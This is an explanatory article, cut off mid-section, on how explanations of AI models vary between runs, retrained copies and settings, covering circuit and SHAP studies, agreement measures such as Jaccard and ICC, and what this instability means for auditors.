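# How much explanations of AI models change from run to run, and what that costs an audit

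## Explanations, reruns and how agreement is measured

An explanation of an AI model is an account of why the model behaves as it does. It may be a set of scores showing which entries in a loan application counted against the applicant, a diagram of the parts of a network that perform a task, or an English phrase describing what one internal component responds to. Developers use explanations to find faults and offer them to auditors and regulators as evidence. Many explanations change when somebody repeats the analysis with another random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in a run), a reworded input, different but equally reasonable settings, or a retrained copy of the model. An auditor who relied on the original explanation may then have to revise their conclusion.

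One well-documented case is that of small networks that combine permutations. A permutation of five objects is a way of reordering them. There are 120, and applying one after another always gives one of the 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained a network with a single hidden layer to predict the result of applying two permutations in turn. They concluded that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and gives the highest score to the answer whose inverse turns the product into the identity matrix. They had four lines of evidence for this. For example, two patterns that the theory predicted accounted for 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores, and deleting the rest did not harm its performance.

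Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the same setup and "came to completely different conclusions". In their account, the network's neurons sort permutations into families called cosets instead of multiplying matrices. One such family is all the permutations that put object 5 in first place. Each neuron helps to rule out one family until a single answer is left. Over 99% of the neurons in the 228 networks they trained showed some clustering by coset. They found no sign of matrix multiplication beyond a trivial case that tracks whether a permutation is odd or even, and they argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted the coset account equally well.

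In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, a third group (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) found both patterns in every network they examined, so the disagreement came from the analysts, not from differences between their networks. Each team had described a real property of single neurons but missed how the neurons fit together. The unified account is also partial. It guarantees at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks and gives no useful guarantee for roughly half. Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions that Stander's team had used as confirmation on a network where the coset account could not hold, and the results still appeared to support that account. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) treats the episode as an auditing problem, because both original papers had passed peer review and an outsider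 had no procedure for choosing between them.

That example used a toy network on a task whose mathematics is completely understood, but the same kind of conflict arises with one tool and one language model. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) ran thousands of defensible variants of an analysis on GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour is located in the model's early layers (41.1% of the analyses that gave a conclusion, a figure Mahale calls the modal share). The second most common was that it is located in the late layers (28.5%). The flip rate, which is the chance that two of the analyses lead to different claims, was 73.2%.

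### Four kinds of explanation

A feature attribution is a set of scores for how much each part of the input, such as a pixel, word or table column, contributed to one output. The simplest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if that part changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that for a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores are just w₁ and w₂. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, and researchers have devised many refinements. Integrated gradients add up the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. SmoothGrad averages the scores over several noisy copies of the input. For images, the scores are usually drawn as a heat map, also called a saliency map.

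A circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections said to carry out one behaviour. The usual way to find one is activation patching. The analyst runs the model on a clean prompt and a corrupted version of it, copies one component's activity from one run into the other, and measures how far the output shifts. A large shift suggests that the component matters. Repeating this for every connection takes a lot of compute, so most tools estimate the shifts from gradients, average them over many prompts and keep the connections that score highest. GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, by the count Mahale uses, and a circuit may keep a few dozen or a few thousand. One check is to run the circuit alone and count how often its answer differs from the full model's.

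Single neurons are hard to use for explaining a model because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, trained to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. An SAE feature is one of those directions, together with the inputs on which it is active. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one recognisable concept. Because the dictionary is learned, the explanation also depends on the SAE's training run.

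SAE features have no labels, and there are thousands of them, so people have a language model label them. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes the usual method. The language model reads a sample of texts on which the feature is active to different degrees and writes a description of perhaps 10 to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). It then uses only that description to predict where the feature will be active in a new text. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

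### What changes between runs

Some explainers use random numbers. SmoothGrad adds random noise, and the labelling routine samples which texts the language model reads. If two runs differ only for this reason, the difference is measurement noise, because the model, the input and the question were the same. *Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) measures this noise by generating ten explanations of the same prediction and averaging their similarity. Fixing the seed hides the variation by repeating the same draw in every run, but the answer remains just as arbitrary.

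The input can also change, as when an auditor rewords a prompt or crops an image in a way that should not matter. A changed explanation is then harder to interpret, because the model may have processed the two versions differently. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, computed the effects of GPT-2 small's edges exactly for individual inputs, so approximation could not add noise. Across inputs of the same type, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. An edge's importance therefore varies from prompt to prompt, and a circuit summarises an average.

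Analysis data and settings are a separate source of variation. The analyst must choose which prompts to average over, how to corrupt them, whether to take a mean or a median, which approximation to use and where to set the cut-off. Published work supports several options for each choice. Mahale crossed seven such choices, using only options already in the literature.

Explanations based on SAEs can also vary because the SAE itself has to be trained. Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different seeds learn different dictionaries, and comparing them requires first deciding which features correspond.

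Finally, the developer may retrain the model itself, which can change what it learns. Chughtai and colleagues argued that every permutation network used the same general algorithm, but which matrix representations a network learned, how many, and in what order varied with the seed. An explanation that changes along with the network may be correct both times. Even so, the change undermines any claim about "the system" that an auditor hopes to carry over to the next version.

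A change in an explanation counts as instability only if what varied should not have mattered, and whether it should have is sometimes debatable. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) found that the scores of written descriptions shifted when a different collection of text was used for testing. The description of a feature that responds to programming code might well score differently on Wikipedia, for good reason. But scores also shifted between the Pile and C4, two general collections of web text, where a difference is much harder to justify.

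### Stability, faithfulness and identifiability

Stability is how closely explanations agree when something that should not matter is changed. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computes. A typical faithfulness test changes the features marked as important, which should change the output, and then those marked as unimportant, which should not. There are many such tests, and they conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that an explanation may pass under one definition of faithfulness and fail under another.

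An explanation can be the same on every run and still be wrong. Adebayo and colleagues tested Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network. They took trained image classifiers and replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top, until all were random. At each step they redrew the saliency maps. The Guided Backpropagation maps did not change, whereas those from plain gradients did. Even when the network could no longer recognize a bird, Guided Backpropagation still produced a crisp outline of one. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple image filter that uses no trained model. Anyone who reran the method on the same picture would get the same map every time, but would learn nothing from it about what the classifier had learned.

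For much the same reason, *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), which deals with anomaly detectors, treats stability only as a useful diagnostic. A method can keep naming the same features even when they barely influence the output. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is more hopeful. It argues that robust interpretations should help to uncover faithful ones, because themes that recur across different interpretations probably reflect the model. That is reasonable as long as the methods do not share a bias. Guided Backpropagation and an edge detector, for example, agree because both trace the outlines in the picture. Agreement starts to count as evidence only once someone has shown that the explanation would differ for a different model.

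Instability doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful, because more than one explanation may be right. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability, which is whether the available evidence singles out one explanation even with unlimited data. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, the logical function that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's behaviour without error. Each of the 85 allowed, on average, 535.8 different readings of its neurons as logic gates, which makes about 45,500 complete explanations that meet the same standard, most of them incompatible with one another. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network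 might implement them. This search found 159 perfect fits, covering both algorithms.

The median number of circuit-based explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, though the effect faded after four functions. These are toy models, and the result may not carry over to language models in the same form. But Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones, and they argue that the burden of proof is on anyone who thinks the problem disappears with scale.

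An explanation can therefore have some of these three properties without the others. If a search program always returned the same one of those 85 circuits, its output would be stable, and faithful in the sense of making no errors, but the choice of circuit would still be arbitrary. In their later paper, Méloux and colleagues also warn that circuits that change from run to run are consistent with non-identifiability but do not establish it, since some of the variation may come from small samples or crude approximations. An auditor can reduce that variation by using more prompts or better estimates, but no amount of data will reduce variation that comes from non-identifiability.

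Some philosophers and practitioners reply that an explanation does not need to be unique, and is good enough if it lets people predict or control the model. How far this helps depends on the claim. The claim that the model ignores the applicant's postcode can hold however many rival circuits are found, as long as none of them uses the postcode. But if the claim is that the decision is made in the early layers, a rival circuit that places it in the late ones contradicts it.

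### Four measures of agreement

For explanations that take the form of a set (the edges of a circuit, say) the standard measure is the Jaccard index, the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index J runs from 0 for sets with nothing in common to 1 for identical sets, and it falls faster than one might expect as the overlap shrinks. Two circuits of 200 edges that share 100 of them have 300 distinct edges between them, so J = 100/300 = 0.33, although each contains half of the other. Two top-10 lists that share 9 items have 11 distinct items between them, so replacing a single item lowers J from 1 to 9/11 = 0.82.

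The index also counts a difference in size as disagreement. A circuit of 50 edges that lies wholly inside a circuit of 200 scores 0.25, even though the two do not conflict. The index treats all edges as equal, and Méloux and colleagues concede that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core inside circuits whose outer parts vary. If two lists name different but almost interchangeable features, the index counts them as disagreeing. Geneticists met this problem early because genes are often highly correlated, and *Stable Feature Selection for Biomarker Discovery* (2010) lists a measure that allows for it.

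Attributions usually come as a score for every feature, and there the common choice is Spearman's rank correlation. The analyst ranks the n features by score in each explanation and takes the difference in rank, d, for each feature. If there are no ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Spearman's ρ is 1 for identical orderings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Because it depends only on order, it is the same whether the leading feature is slightly or overwhelmingly ahead. It also gives the bottom of the ranking as much weight as the top, which rarely suits an audit. For example, two rankings of 100 features might be identical except that the features in places 1 to 10 have swapped with those in places 11 to 20. Twenty features have each moved ten places, so Σd² = 2,000 and ρ = 0.988. The two top-ten lists have no features in common, even though ρ is close to 1.

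Measured agreement can also depend on whether analysts keep the sign of attribution scores. A negative score marks evidence against the prediction, and some analysts drop the sign before ranking. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the weights of a large image classifier, the maps from integrated gradients still correlated well with the originals if the comparison used absolute values. With signs kept, the correlation between the same maps fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

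Top-k overlap deals with the top of the list directly. It is the number of items that two top-k lists share, divided by k:

overlap = |A ∩ B| / k

If two top-ten feature lists share nine features, their overlap is 0.9 but their Jaccard index is 0.82, so a reader needs to know which of the two a study reports. Overlap ignores the order within each list and everything below the cut-off. If the tenth and eleventh features have nearly equal scores, a trivial change can swap them and lower the measured agreement. The conclusion may also depend on whether the analyst compared the top 5 or the top 20 features.

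The intraclass correlation (ICC) suits a different situation, in which each of many items receives a numerical score several times over, as when an analyst scores the descriptions of 250 SAE features and then repeats the exercise. It is the share of variation in the scores that comes from real differences between items and not from remeasurement:

ICC = σ²(between) / (σ²(between) + σ²(within))

With a variance of 0.03 between items and 0.01 within them, the ICC is 0.75. van der Ben and colleagues follow the usual bands, in which an ICC below 0.50 is poor, 0.50 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 is good, and above 0.90 is excellent. The ICC can expose instability that averages hide. In their tests on the small model Pythia-160M, the mean score on one metric stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, but the ICC for the same comparison was 0.15 because individual features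 changed rank.

The ICC depends on which items are in the sample. If the analyst keeps only features of similar quality, so that the variance between them drops to 0.005, the same measurement noise gives an ICC of 0.33. A low value can therefore mean noisy scoring or a uniform set of items. The ICC also requires the same items to exist in every run, which is true of pixels and of edges in a fixed network but not of features from two separately trained SAEs.

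### Agreement compared with chance

None of these numbers means much until it is set against what unrelated explanations would score. If two analysts each picked 200 edges at random from GPT-2 small's 32,491, they would share 200 × 200 / 32,491 edges on average, or about 1.2. The expected Jaccard index is close to

k / (2N − k) = 200 / (64,982 − 200) ≈ 0.003

The index of 0.33 for the two circuits that share 100 edges is therefore about 108 times the chance level. Even for a pair that shares only 20 edges, the index of 0.05 is 17 times the chance level. But two random top-10 lists drawn from a table with just 20 columns would share five items on average and score about 0.33, so the same index there shows no agreement beyond chance.

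To test whether an overlap could be due to chance, one can use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement, to compute the probability that two random sets would share at least that many items. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) applies this test to sets of ten attention heads, the components that move information between words in a language model. GPT-2 small has 144 such heads, so two random sets of ten would share four or more about twice in a thousand tries. Sharing four gives a Jaccard index of only 0.25, but it is strong evidence that the two analyses picked up something in common.

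An index above chance is weak evidence that circuits agree. Mahale's circuits had a mean pairwise index of 0.14, about 45 times the chance level for circuits of the median size, but they still led to contradictory claims about early and late layers. As Mahale says, it is easy to beat chance in a space of 32,491 edges. An auditor needs to compare the index with both chance and full agreement.

Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, combined the two in one number, which is 0 at chance and 1 for identical lists. For lists of length k that share o items out of t, *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) gives it as

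KI = (o·t − k²) / (k(t − k))

The two circuits that share 100 edges score 0.50, and the two lists from the 20-column table that share five items score 0. van der Ben and colleagues prefer to divide the observed index by the chance value and report the "lift". The same pair of circuits can therefore be correctly reported as 0.33, 0.50 or 108 times chance. In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) counted at least 15 stability measures in use and checked them against five requirements, including correction for chance and the ability to handle lists of different lengths. Kuncheva's index fails the requirement on lengths. None of the 15 met all five requirements, and they proposed a measure that does. They also repeated an older warning that having so many measures to choose from can lead researchers, perhaps without noticing, to pick the one that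 makes their method look best.

Random picking is a lenient baseline because explanations can resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the trained model, as the saliency maps did. Methods that multiply the gradient by the input reproduce shapes from the picture, so two maps from networks with unrelated weights may correlate well above zero. Adebayo and colleagues used a stricter comparison, which runs the same explainer on a network with random weights to see how much of the agreement remains.

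## Feature attributions when the explainer is rerun or the model retrained

When the list of top factors changes, an auditor needs to find out whether random sampling in the explainer or retraining the model caused the change. More computation reduces sampling noise but not differences due to retraining.

### How LIME and SHAP produce scores

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around a single input. In *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) applied it to networks that predict how authentic people will find an image. Their program divides the image into at most 150 patches of similar colour and texture, then makes 1,200 altered copies. In each copy, every patch has a 70% chance of staying unchanged and is otherwise filled with the image's average colour.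 The network scores all the copies, and a linear regression learns to predict those scores from which patches were left visible, giving more weight to copies close to the original. Each patch's regression coefficient is its attribution.

The random seed determines which combinations of patches are hidden in the copies, so changing it changes the coefficients slightly. Making more copies reduces this noise, but if a linear regression is a poor substitute for the network, the coefficients will become stable and still describe the network badly. Re Depaolini and Hasson therefore also measured how well the regression fitted each image.

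SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The players are the input features and the payoff is the model's output. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

Here d is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the rest take values from other people's records, known as the background data.

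Suppose a model uses only income and existing credit lines, and its average estimate of default risk over the background data is 0.30. Filling in this applicant's income raises the estimate to 0.50, filling in only their credit lines raises it to 0.40, and filling in both raises it to 0.70. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.25. Credit lines add 0.10 if they come first and 0.20 if they come second, so their score is 0.15. The two scores sum to 0.40, the difference between the estimate for this applicant and the average estimate.

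Two features give four sets to evaluate, and 16 give 65,536. Kernel SHAP, a version that works with any model, therefore evaluates a sample of the sets when there are too many. It also usually averages over a sample of background rows, because using every training record would be slow. A different sample of sets or rows can change the scores. TreeSHAP, a version for models built from decision trees, avoids sampling the sets by computing the scores from the structure of the trees.

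### What it costs to remove sampling noise

Suppose two features have true scores of 0.12 and 0.10, and sampling gives each estimate a standard error of 0.02. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the difference between the estimates has a standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028. The chance that a run puts the features in the wrong order is

Φ(−0.02 / 0.028) = Φ(−0.71) ≈ 0.24

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. So the two features swap places in about 24% of reruns. Two reruns disagree with each other more often still, about 36% of the time (2 × 0.24 × 0.76), because either one may have the wrong order. Standard errors fall with the square root of the sample size. Sixteen times as many samples therefore cut each error to 0.005 and the chance of a wrong order to Φ(−2.83), or about 0.2%.

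Whether using sixteen times as many samples is practical depends on how many cases need explaining. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) needed about 24 hours on one data-centre chip to explain 9,000 credit decisions with 100 background rows, or just under ten seconds per applicant. If computing time grows in proportion to the rows, 1,600 rows would take about two and a half minutes per applicant. An auditor could then check a dozen files in about half an hour, but explaining all 9,000 decisions would take 16 days.

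Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compared sampling noise with retraining on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 30 measurements per tumour and therefore 435 pairs of features. They called a pair unstable if the order of its two features changed more than 10% of the time. When they ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one small neural network, 11% of the pairs were unstable with 50 background rows and 4% with 200. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% of the pairs were unstable.

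Sampling noise is sometimes larger. Hwang and colleagues used four tabular datasets and five types of model, from single decision trees to FT-Transformer, a transformer for tables. For each case, they ran one experiment that varied the background rows with the model fixed, and another that varied the training seed with the explainer fixed. Each experiment produced five explanations of the same case, giving ten pairs to compare. They measured how far the scores moved (the Euclidean distance between the two lists) and how much the top-three features overlapped (the Jaccard index). They set a threshold for a large difference on each measure by simulating randomly perturbed explanations.

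When the background rows changed but the model stayed the same, the distance between scores exceeded its threshold in about 0% of comparisons for every dataset and model. For the FT-Transformer, the distance between top-three lists exceeded its threshold in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Both results can hold because a small change in scores can reorder the features. If the top two features score 0.030 and 0.028 in one run and swap values in the next, their order changes, but the scores move a distance of only 0.003. The formula that Hwang and colleagues used gives a much larger threshold, about 0.125, for a dataset with ten features.

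Part of the contrast comes from the thresholds. Hwang and colleagues set their random simulations to roughly match the variation they had observed, and replacing one feature in the top three is enough to exceed the threshold for lists. Counting how often the top feature changed avoids this problem. On Give Me Some Credit, a set of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs on the same trained FT-Transformer for the same applicant. On two smaller datasets, German Credit and Diabetes, the usual top feature stayed first in about 96% to 97% of runs. The top feature can therefore be nearly fixed or change often, and an auditor cannot tell which from a single run. The model's confidence is not a reliable guide either, since two runs on one confident loan refusal produced top-three lists with no features in common.

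Choosing the background rows more carefully helps a little. A method that picks rows to represent the whole training set lowered the 42.9% to 32.0%. Replacing the rows with the centres of 100 clusters made reruns nearly identical, but it also changed what SHAP was estimating, because the cluster centres are not the original population. For a decision tree on the same credit data, the top three features then differed from those computed with the full background in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for ordinary random rows.

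Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did on the two small datasets (392 and 988 records), while the background rows mattered more on the two large ones (about 45,000 each). Hwang and colleagues could not completely separate the two effects, because Kernel SHAP also samples feature sets on German Credit and their seed did not control that step. Still, the pattern makes sense, since a wider range of models can fit a small training set equally well.

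### Retrained models that give the same answers

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) proved in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that retrained models can agree on every decision and still have unrelated gradients. For any binary classifier H that outputs the sign of a function, and any other function g that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable, there is a function ĥ whose sign gives every input the same label as H. The gradient of ĥ equals that of g everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary.

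The proof is a simple construction. Suppose H approves anyone with an income above 30,000, and g is a wavy function of shoe size that stays between −1 and 1. The function ĥ is g + 2 above the income threshold and g − 2 below it, with a steep transition between the two. It is positive exactly when income is above 30,000, so it approves the same people as H. But away from the threshold, the gradient of ĥ with respect to income is zero, so a gradient-based attribution would assign all the importance to shoe size.

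The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, but not that training often produces them. It is also specifically about gradients. SHAP would do better on this example because it swaps in other people's incomes, and the output would jump by about 4 whenever a swap moved the income across the line.

Black and colleagues trained 500 neural networks on each of several datasets, changing only the seed. They drew 24 at random and compared the gradients of every pair on the same test cases. In a second experiment, they left a different row out of the training data for each network. The table gives the average top-five overlap between two explanations. For comparison, its first column shows the overlap between one network's explanations of two different cases.

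| Dataset | Different cases, same network | Same case, new seed | Same case, one training row changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Seizure | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.25 |
| Warfarin | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.92 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Adult | 0.46 | 0.83 | 0.89 |

Retraining a network can leave its explanations nearly intact or replace most of them, even when accuracy barely changes. On German Credit, retraining changed an applicant's explanation about as much as switching to a different applicant would have. Differing predictions account for some of that change, since the 24 networks disagreed on the labels of 57% of applicants. On the Seizure data, the networks were about 97.5% accurate and disagreed on only 6% of recordings, yet their lists of the five most important features for the same recording overlapped no more than lists for unrelated recordings.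 By contrast, networks trained on the Adult census data shared about four of their top five features.

### Why correlated features swap places

Much of this variation comes from features that carry nearly the same information. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the models 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ make identical predictions and so fit the data equally well, but their attributions rank the two features in opposite orders.

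Caraker and colleagues turned this into an impossibility theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average size of a feature's SHAP scores. No such ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once if training can produce models that rank two correlated features in opposite orders, a condition they call the Rashomon property. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places feature j above feature k whenever the model's score for j is higher. It is stable if it stays the same across trained models, and complete if it orders every pair of features, with no ties.

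The proof is short. Suppose salary scores above bonus in one model and below it in another. A complete ranking has to put one of them first, say salary. A stable ranking must then put salary first for both models. But a ranking that is faithful to the second model puts bonus first, so no ranking can be complete, stable and faithful for both models.

This result follows mostly from the definitions, since no single list can match two models that really do differ. How often training produces such models is an empirical question. Caraker and colleagues argue that it is close to inevitable when the features are interchangeable and training involves chance. Their main example is gradient boosting, which builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. Whichever of two correlated features is used first absorbs most of the signal they share, and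 the other gets what is left. In an idealised version, the ratio of their scores is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so it should be about 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. In simulations at that correlation, the first feature appeared in the trees only 1.3 to 2.5 times as often as the others, depending on tree depth. The mechanism seems real but much weaker than the formula suggests. Random forests, which train their trees independently, should spread the credit more evenly.

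The order of two features changes from run to run only when they are both correlated and similarly important. In a set of 32,581 Lending Club loans, a borrower's age and the length of their credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age contributed about three times as much and always ranked higher. Caraker and colleagues found no unstable pairs among the correlated features in that data.

In their main experiment, they trained 50 gradient-boosted models on the breast cancer data with XGBoost and explained them with TreeSHAP. When only the seed changed, 102 of the 435 feature pairs (23%) were unstable. When each seed also changed the split between training and test data, the number rose to 162 (37%). They attribute the increase to the changing test sets, although the models were also trained on different rows. In the second setup, the worst tumour perimeter and the worst tumour area, which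 have a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in 48% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance.

A developer can remove this instability across seeds by switching off XGBoost's random subsampling, which makes all 50 seeds give the same model. But the ranking still depends on which patients are in the training set. When Caraker and colleagues switched off subsampling and trained each model on a different 80% of the data, 45 pairs were still unstable.

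They also surveyed 77 public datasets, training 20 models on each, and found at least one unstable pair of correlated features in 68% of them. A dataset with hundreds of pairs can easily meet that criterion, and the unstable pair may rank low in importance. A lending simulation by Caraker and colleagues comes closer to what an applicant would notice. They generated 10,000 applications with five correlated kinds of income, including salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants refused, 43.2% would have received a different main reason depending on which model the lender had kept.

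### When the settings vary too

Retraining often changes the settings as well as the seed. In *EvoXplain*, Bensmail (2026) trained 1,000 logistic regressions on each of ten splits of the breast cancer data, varying how strongly the training penalised large weights. The models were all about equally accurate, between 95.6% and 97.6% on average, but in every split their SHAP explanations fell into two clusters, with roughly two thirds of the models in one and a third in the other. The clusters differed in the importance given to measurements of size and of shape.

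When Bensmail fixed the penalty, the two clusters merged into one. The program that fits these regressions always produces the same model from the same data and penalty, so the variation came from the settings and not from random seeds. Bensmail nevertheless argues that the clusters are not a by-product of the settings, because each contains models from the full range of penalties. This is hard to reconcile with the penalty fully determining the model, and with Bensmail's own statement that the explanations trace a smooth arc as the penalty changes.

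The clustering may also exaggerate the split. Bensmail's method subtracts the average explanation from each one and rescales what remains to length 1. If explanations vary along a single line, that step alone sends those on either side of the average to two opposite points. The safer conclusion is that a routine choice of penalty can shift the explanation considerably without affecting accuracy. The choice can also change predictions for individual patients. Representative models from the two clusters gave one malignant tumour probabilities of 0.72 and 0.04, so in that case the explanations differed because the models themselves differed.

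### Images and text

Attributions for images seem to depend more on the choice of network than on the seed. Re Depaolini and Hasson took six networks already trained on other pictures and trained each to predict human ratings of authenticity for 1,367 AI-generated images. They repeated this training ten times per network and drew heat maps with several methods, including Grad-CAM, which combines the patterns detected in a late layer, weighted by how strongly each affects the output. For each image, they correlated the ten maps from each network with one another, then averaged the ten and compared the averages between networks.

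Attribution maps from the same network were typically stable across seeds, especially for EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins, two of the six networks. Maps from different networks generally agreed only weakly, even when the networks predicted the ratings about equally well. An auditor who reran only one network with new seeds might therefore conclude that the highlighted regions are what makes a picture look authentic, even though another network that is about as accurate would highlight different regions.

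The stability across seeds is also partly a result of the study's design. Re Depaolini and Hasson froze the pretrained networks and trained only a small module on top, so a new seed could change how the module combined the visual features but not the features themselves. They did this because 1,367 images are too few to retrain the whole network. A developer who trains a network from scratch should expect more variation than they found.

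Such comparisons also depend on the attribution method. In a 2026 study of chest X-ray models, the stability ranking of three networks reversed when the attribution method changed.

The evidence on text is thinner. Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, five times to recognise positive and negative film reviews. They measured each word's importance by its attention, the weight the model gives that word when processing the others. The order of importance changed between seeds in 14.5% of the pairs of neighbouring words they examined, whether the models were trained for one pass over the data or three. If one of the five models orders two words differently from the rest, four of the ten possible pairs of models disagree, which is enough to count that word pair as unstable. The word pairs included "not" and "bad", whose order matters when checking whether the model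 understands negation. Caraker and colleagues call the result preliminary because attention weights are not SHAP scores and their theorem does not cover them.

### Averages, ties and intervals

The obvious remedy is to train several models and average their attributions. Caraker and colleagues call their version DASH. If the scores of two features differ by Δ on average, and that difference has a standard deviation of σ between models, then an average over M models puts the features in the wrong order with probability

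Φ(−Δ√M / σ)

Averaging attributions over retrained models reduces their variation by the same arithmetic as averaging out sampling noise, but each extra observation requires another training run. In a simulation with groups of features correlated at 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced the disagreement within groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Resampling the data used to explain a single model left the disagreement at 18.8%, because resampling reduces only the explainer's noise.

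Real data can require far more models. For tumour perimeter and area, the difference between the two features is only about 0.15 standard deviations, and by the formula it takes about 120 models to reduce the chance of a wrong order to 5%. In the experiment, disagreement was 44.8% with one model, 45.2% with ten and 29.8% with 25. It fell to zero at 50, but only 50 models existed, so the averages being compared may all have been identical. The formula gives a 14% chance of a wrong order for 50 models.

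Reporting a tie is more sensible when two features are this close. An analyst can put a confidence interval around each score and rank only the pairs whose intervals do not overlap. In the same simulation, this ranked about 22 of 40 pairs, with 3.1% disagreement among them. The method gives up completeness, since it leaves some pairs unranked, and this is one of the options the impossibility theorem allows. Caraker and colleagues suggest telling readers that the features in such a group are interchangeable and reporting the group's total contribution.

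They also offer a test of which pairs are safe to rank. It divides the average difference by its standard error and treats anything above 1.96 as stable. This is too lenient for judging a single model. By their formula, a pair that just passes with five models would still be ranked in the opposite order in about 19% of individual retrained models, since Φ(−1.96/√5) = 0.19. With enough models, even a tiny average difference passes, although almost half of the individual models may rank the pair the other way. The test shows whether the average difference is reliably different from zero, so the spread between models has to be reported separately.

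The main objection to averaging is that the result explains the group of models and not the one in use. DASH leaves the deployed model unchanged and trains the others only to explain it. Suppose the deployed model relies mainly on salary, while the other 24 are divided between salary and bonus. An applicant it refuses would then read that salary and bonus mattered equally, even though the decision depended mainly on salary. Bensmail raises a similar concern about averages in general. In the breast cancer experiment, the average explanation fell in a sparse area between the clusters, so it resembled few of the trained models.

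The objection is much weaker if the developer deploys the whole group of models, as Black and colleagues propose. Their selective ensemble takes a vote among the models and answers only if the winning label has a statistically significant lead. With ten models, at least nine must agree on a yes-or-no question. With five, it never answers, because even a unanimous vote isn't significant (p = 0.0625). Ensembles of ten never gave conflicting answers on the test cases, but they declined to answer 29.1% of the time on German Credit and 2.6% to 5.9% of the time on the other datasets. The ensembles' averaged attributions also agreed more closely with each other as the number of models per ensemble grew.

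Even then, the average has to match what the system computes. If the system averages its models' outputs, the average of their gradients is exactly the system's gradient, and the same is true of signed SHAP scores. DASH averages absolute values, so its scores don't match the system's. If a feature adds 0.1 to one model's output and subtracts 0.1 from another's, it has no effect on their average, but DASH would give it an importance of 0.1. If the models vote instead, as they do in a selective ensemble, averaged gradients only approximate what decides the outcome.

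Caraker and colleagues accept that an average is unsuitable for examining one deployed model. They recommend reporting that model's own SHAP scores, with a warning about instability, alongside the average. An auditor could then write that this model relied mainly on salary when it refused the applicant, and that some retrained copies relied mainly on salary and others on bonus.

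## Attributions for near-duplicate images and paraphrased text

An attribution can also change even when the model stays the same and the explainer uses no random numbers. Two photographs that look identical, or two sentences that mean the same thing, may get the same prediction but very different attribution scores.

### Why scores change when the prediction does not

Suppose a model outputs the larger of its two inputs, which a very small neural network can do. For the inputs 0.501 and 0.500, it outputs 0.501. The gradient is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second, because a tiny change to the second has no effect. Swapping the two values changes each input by only 0.001 and leaves the output at 0.501, but the gradient is now 0 for the first input and 1 for the second.

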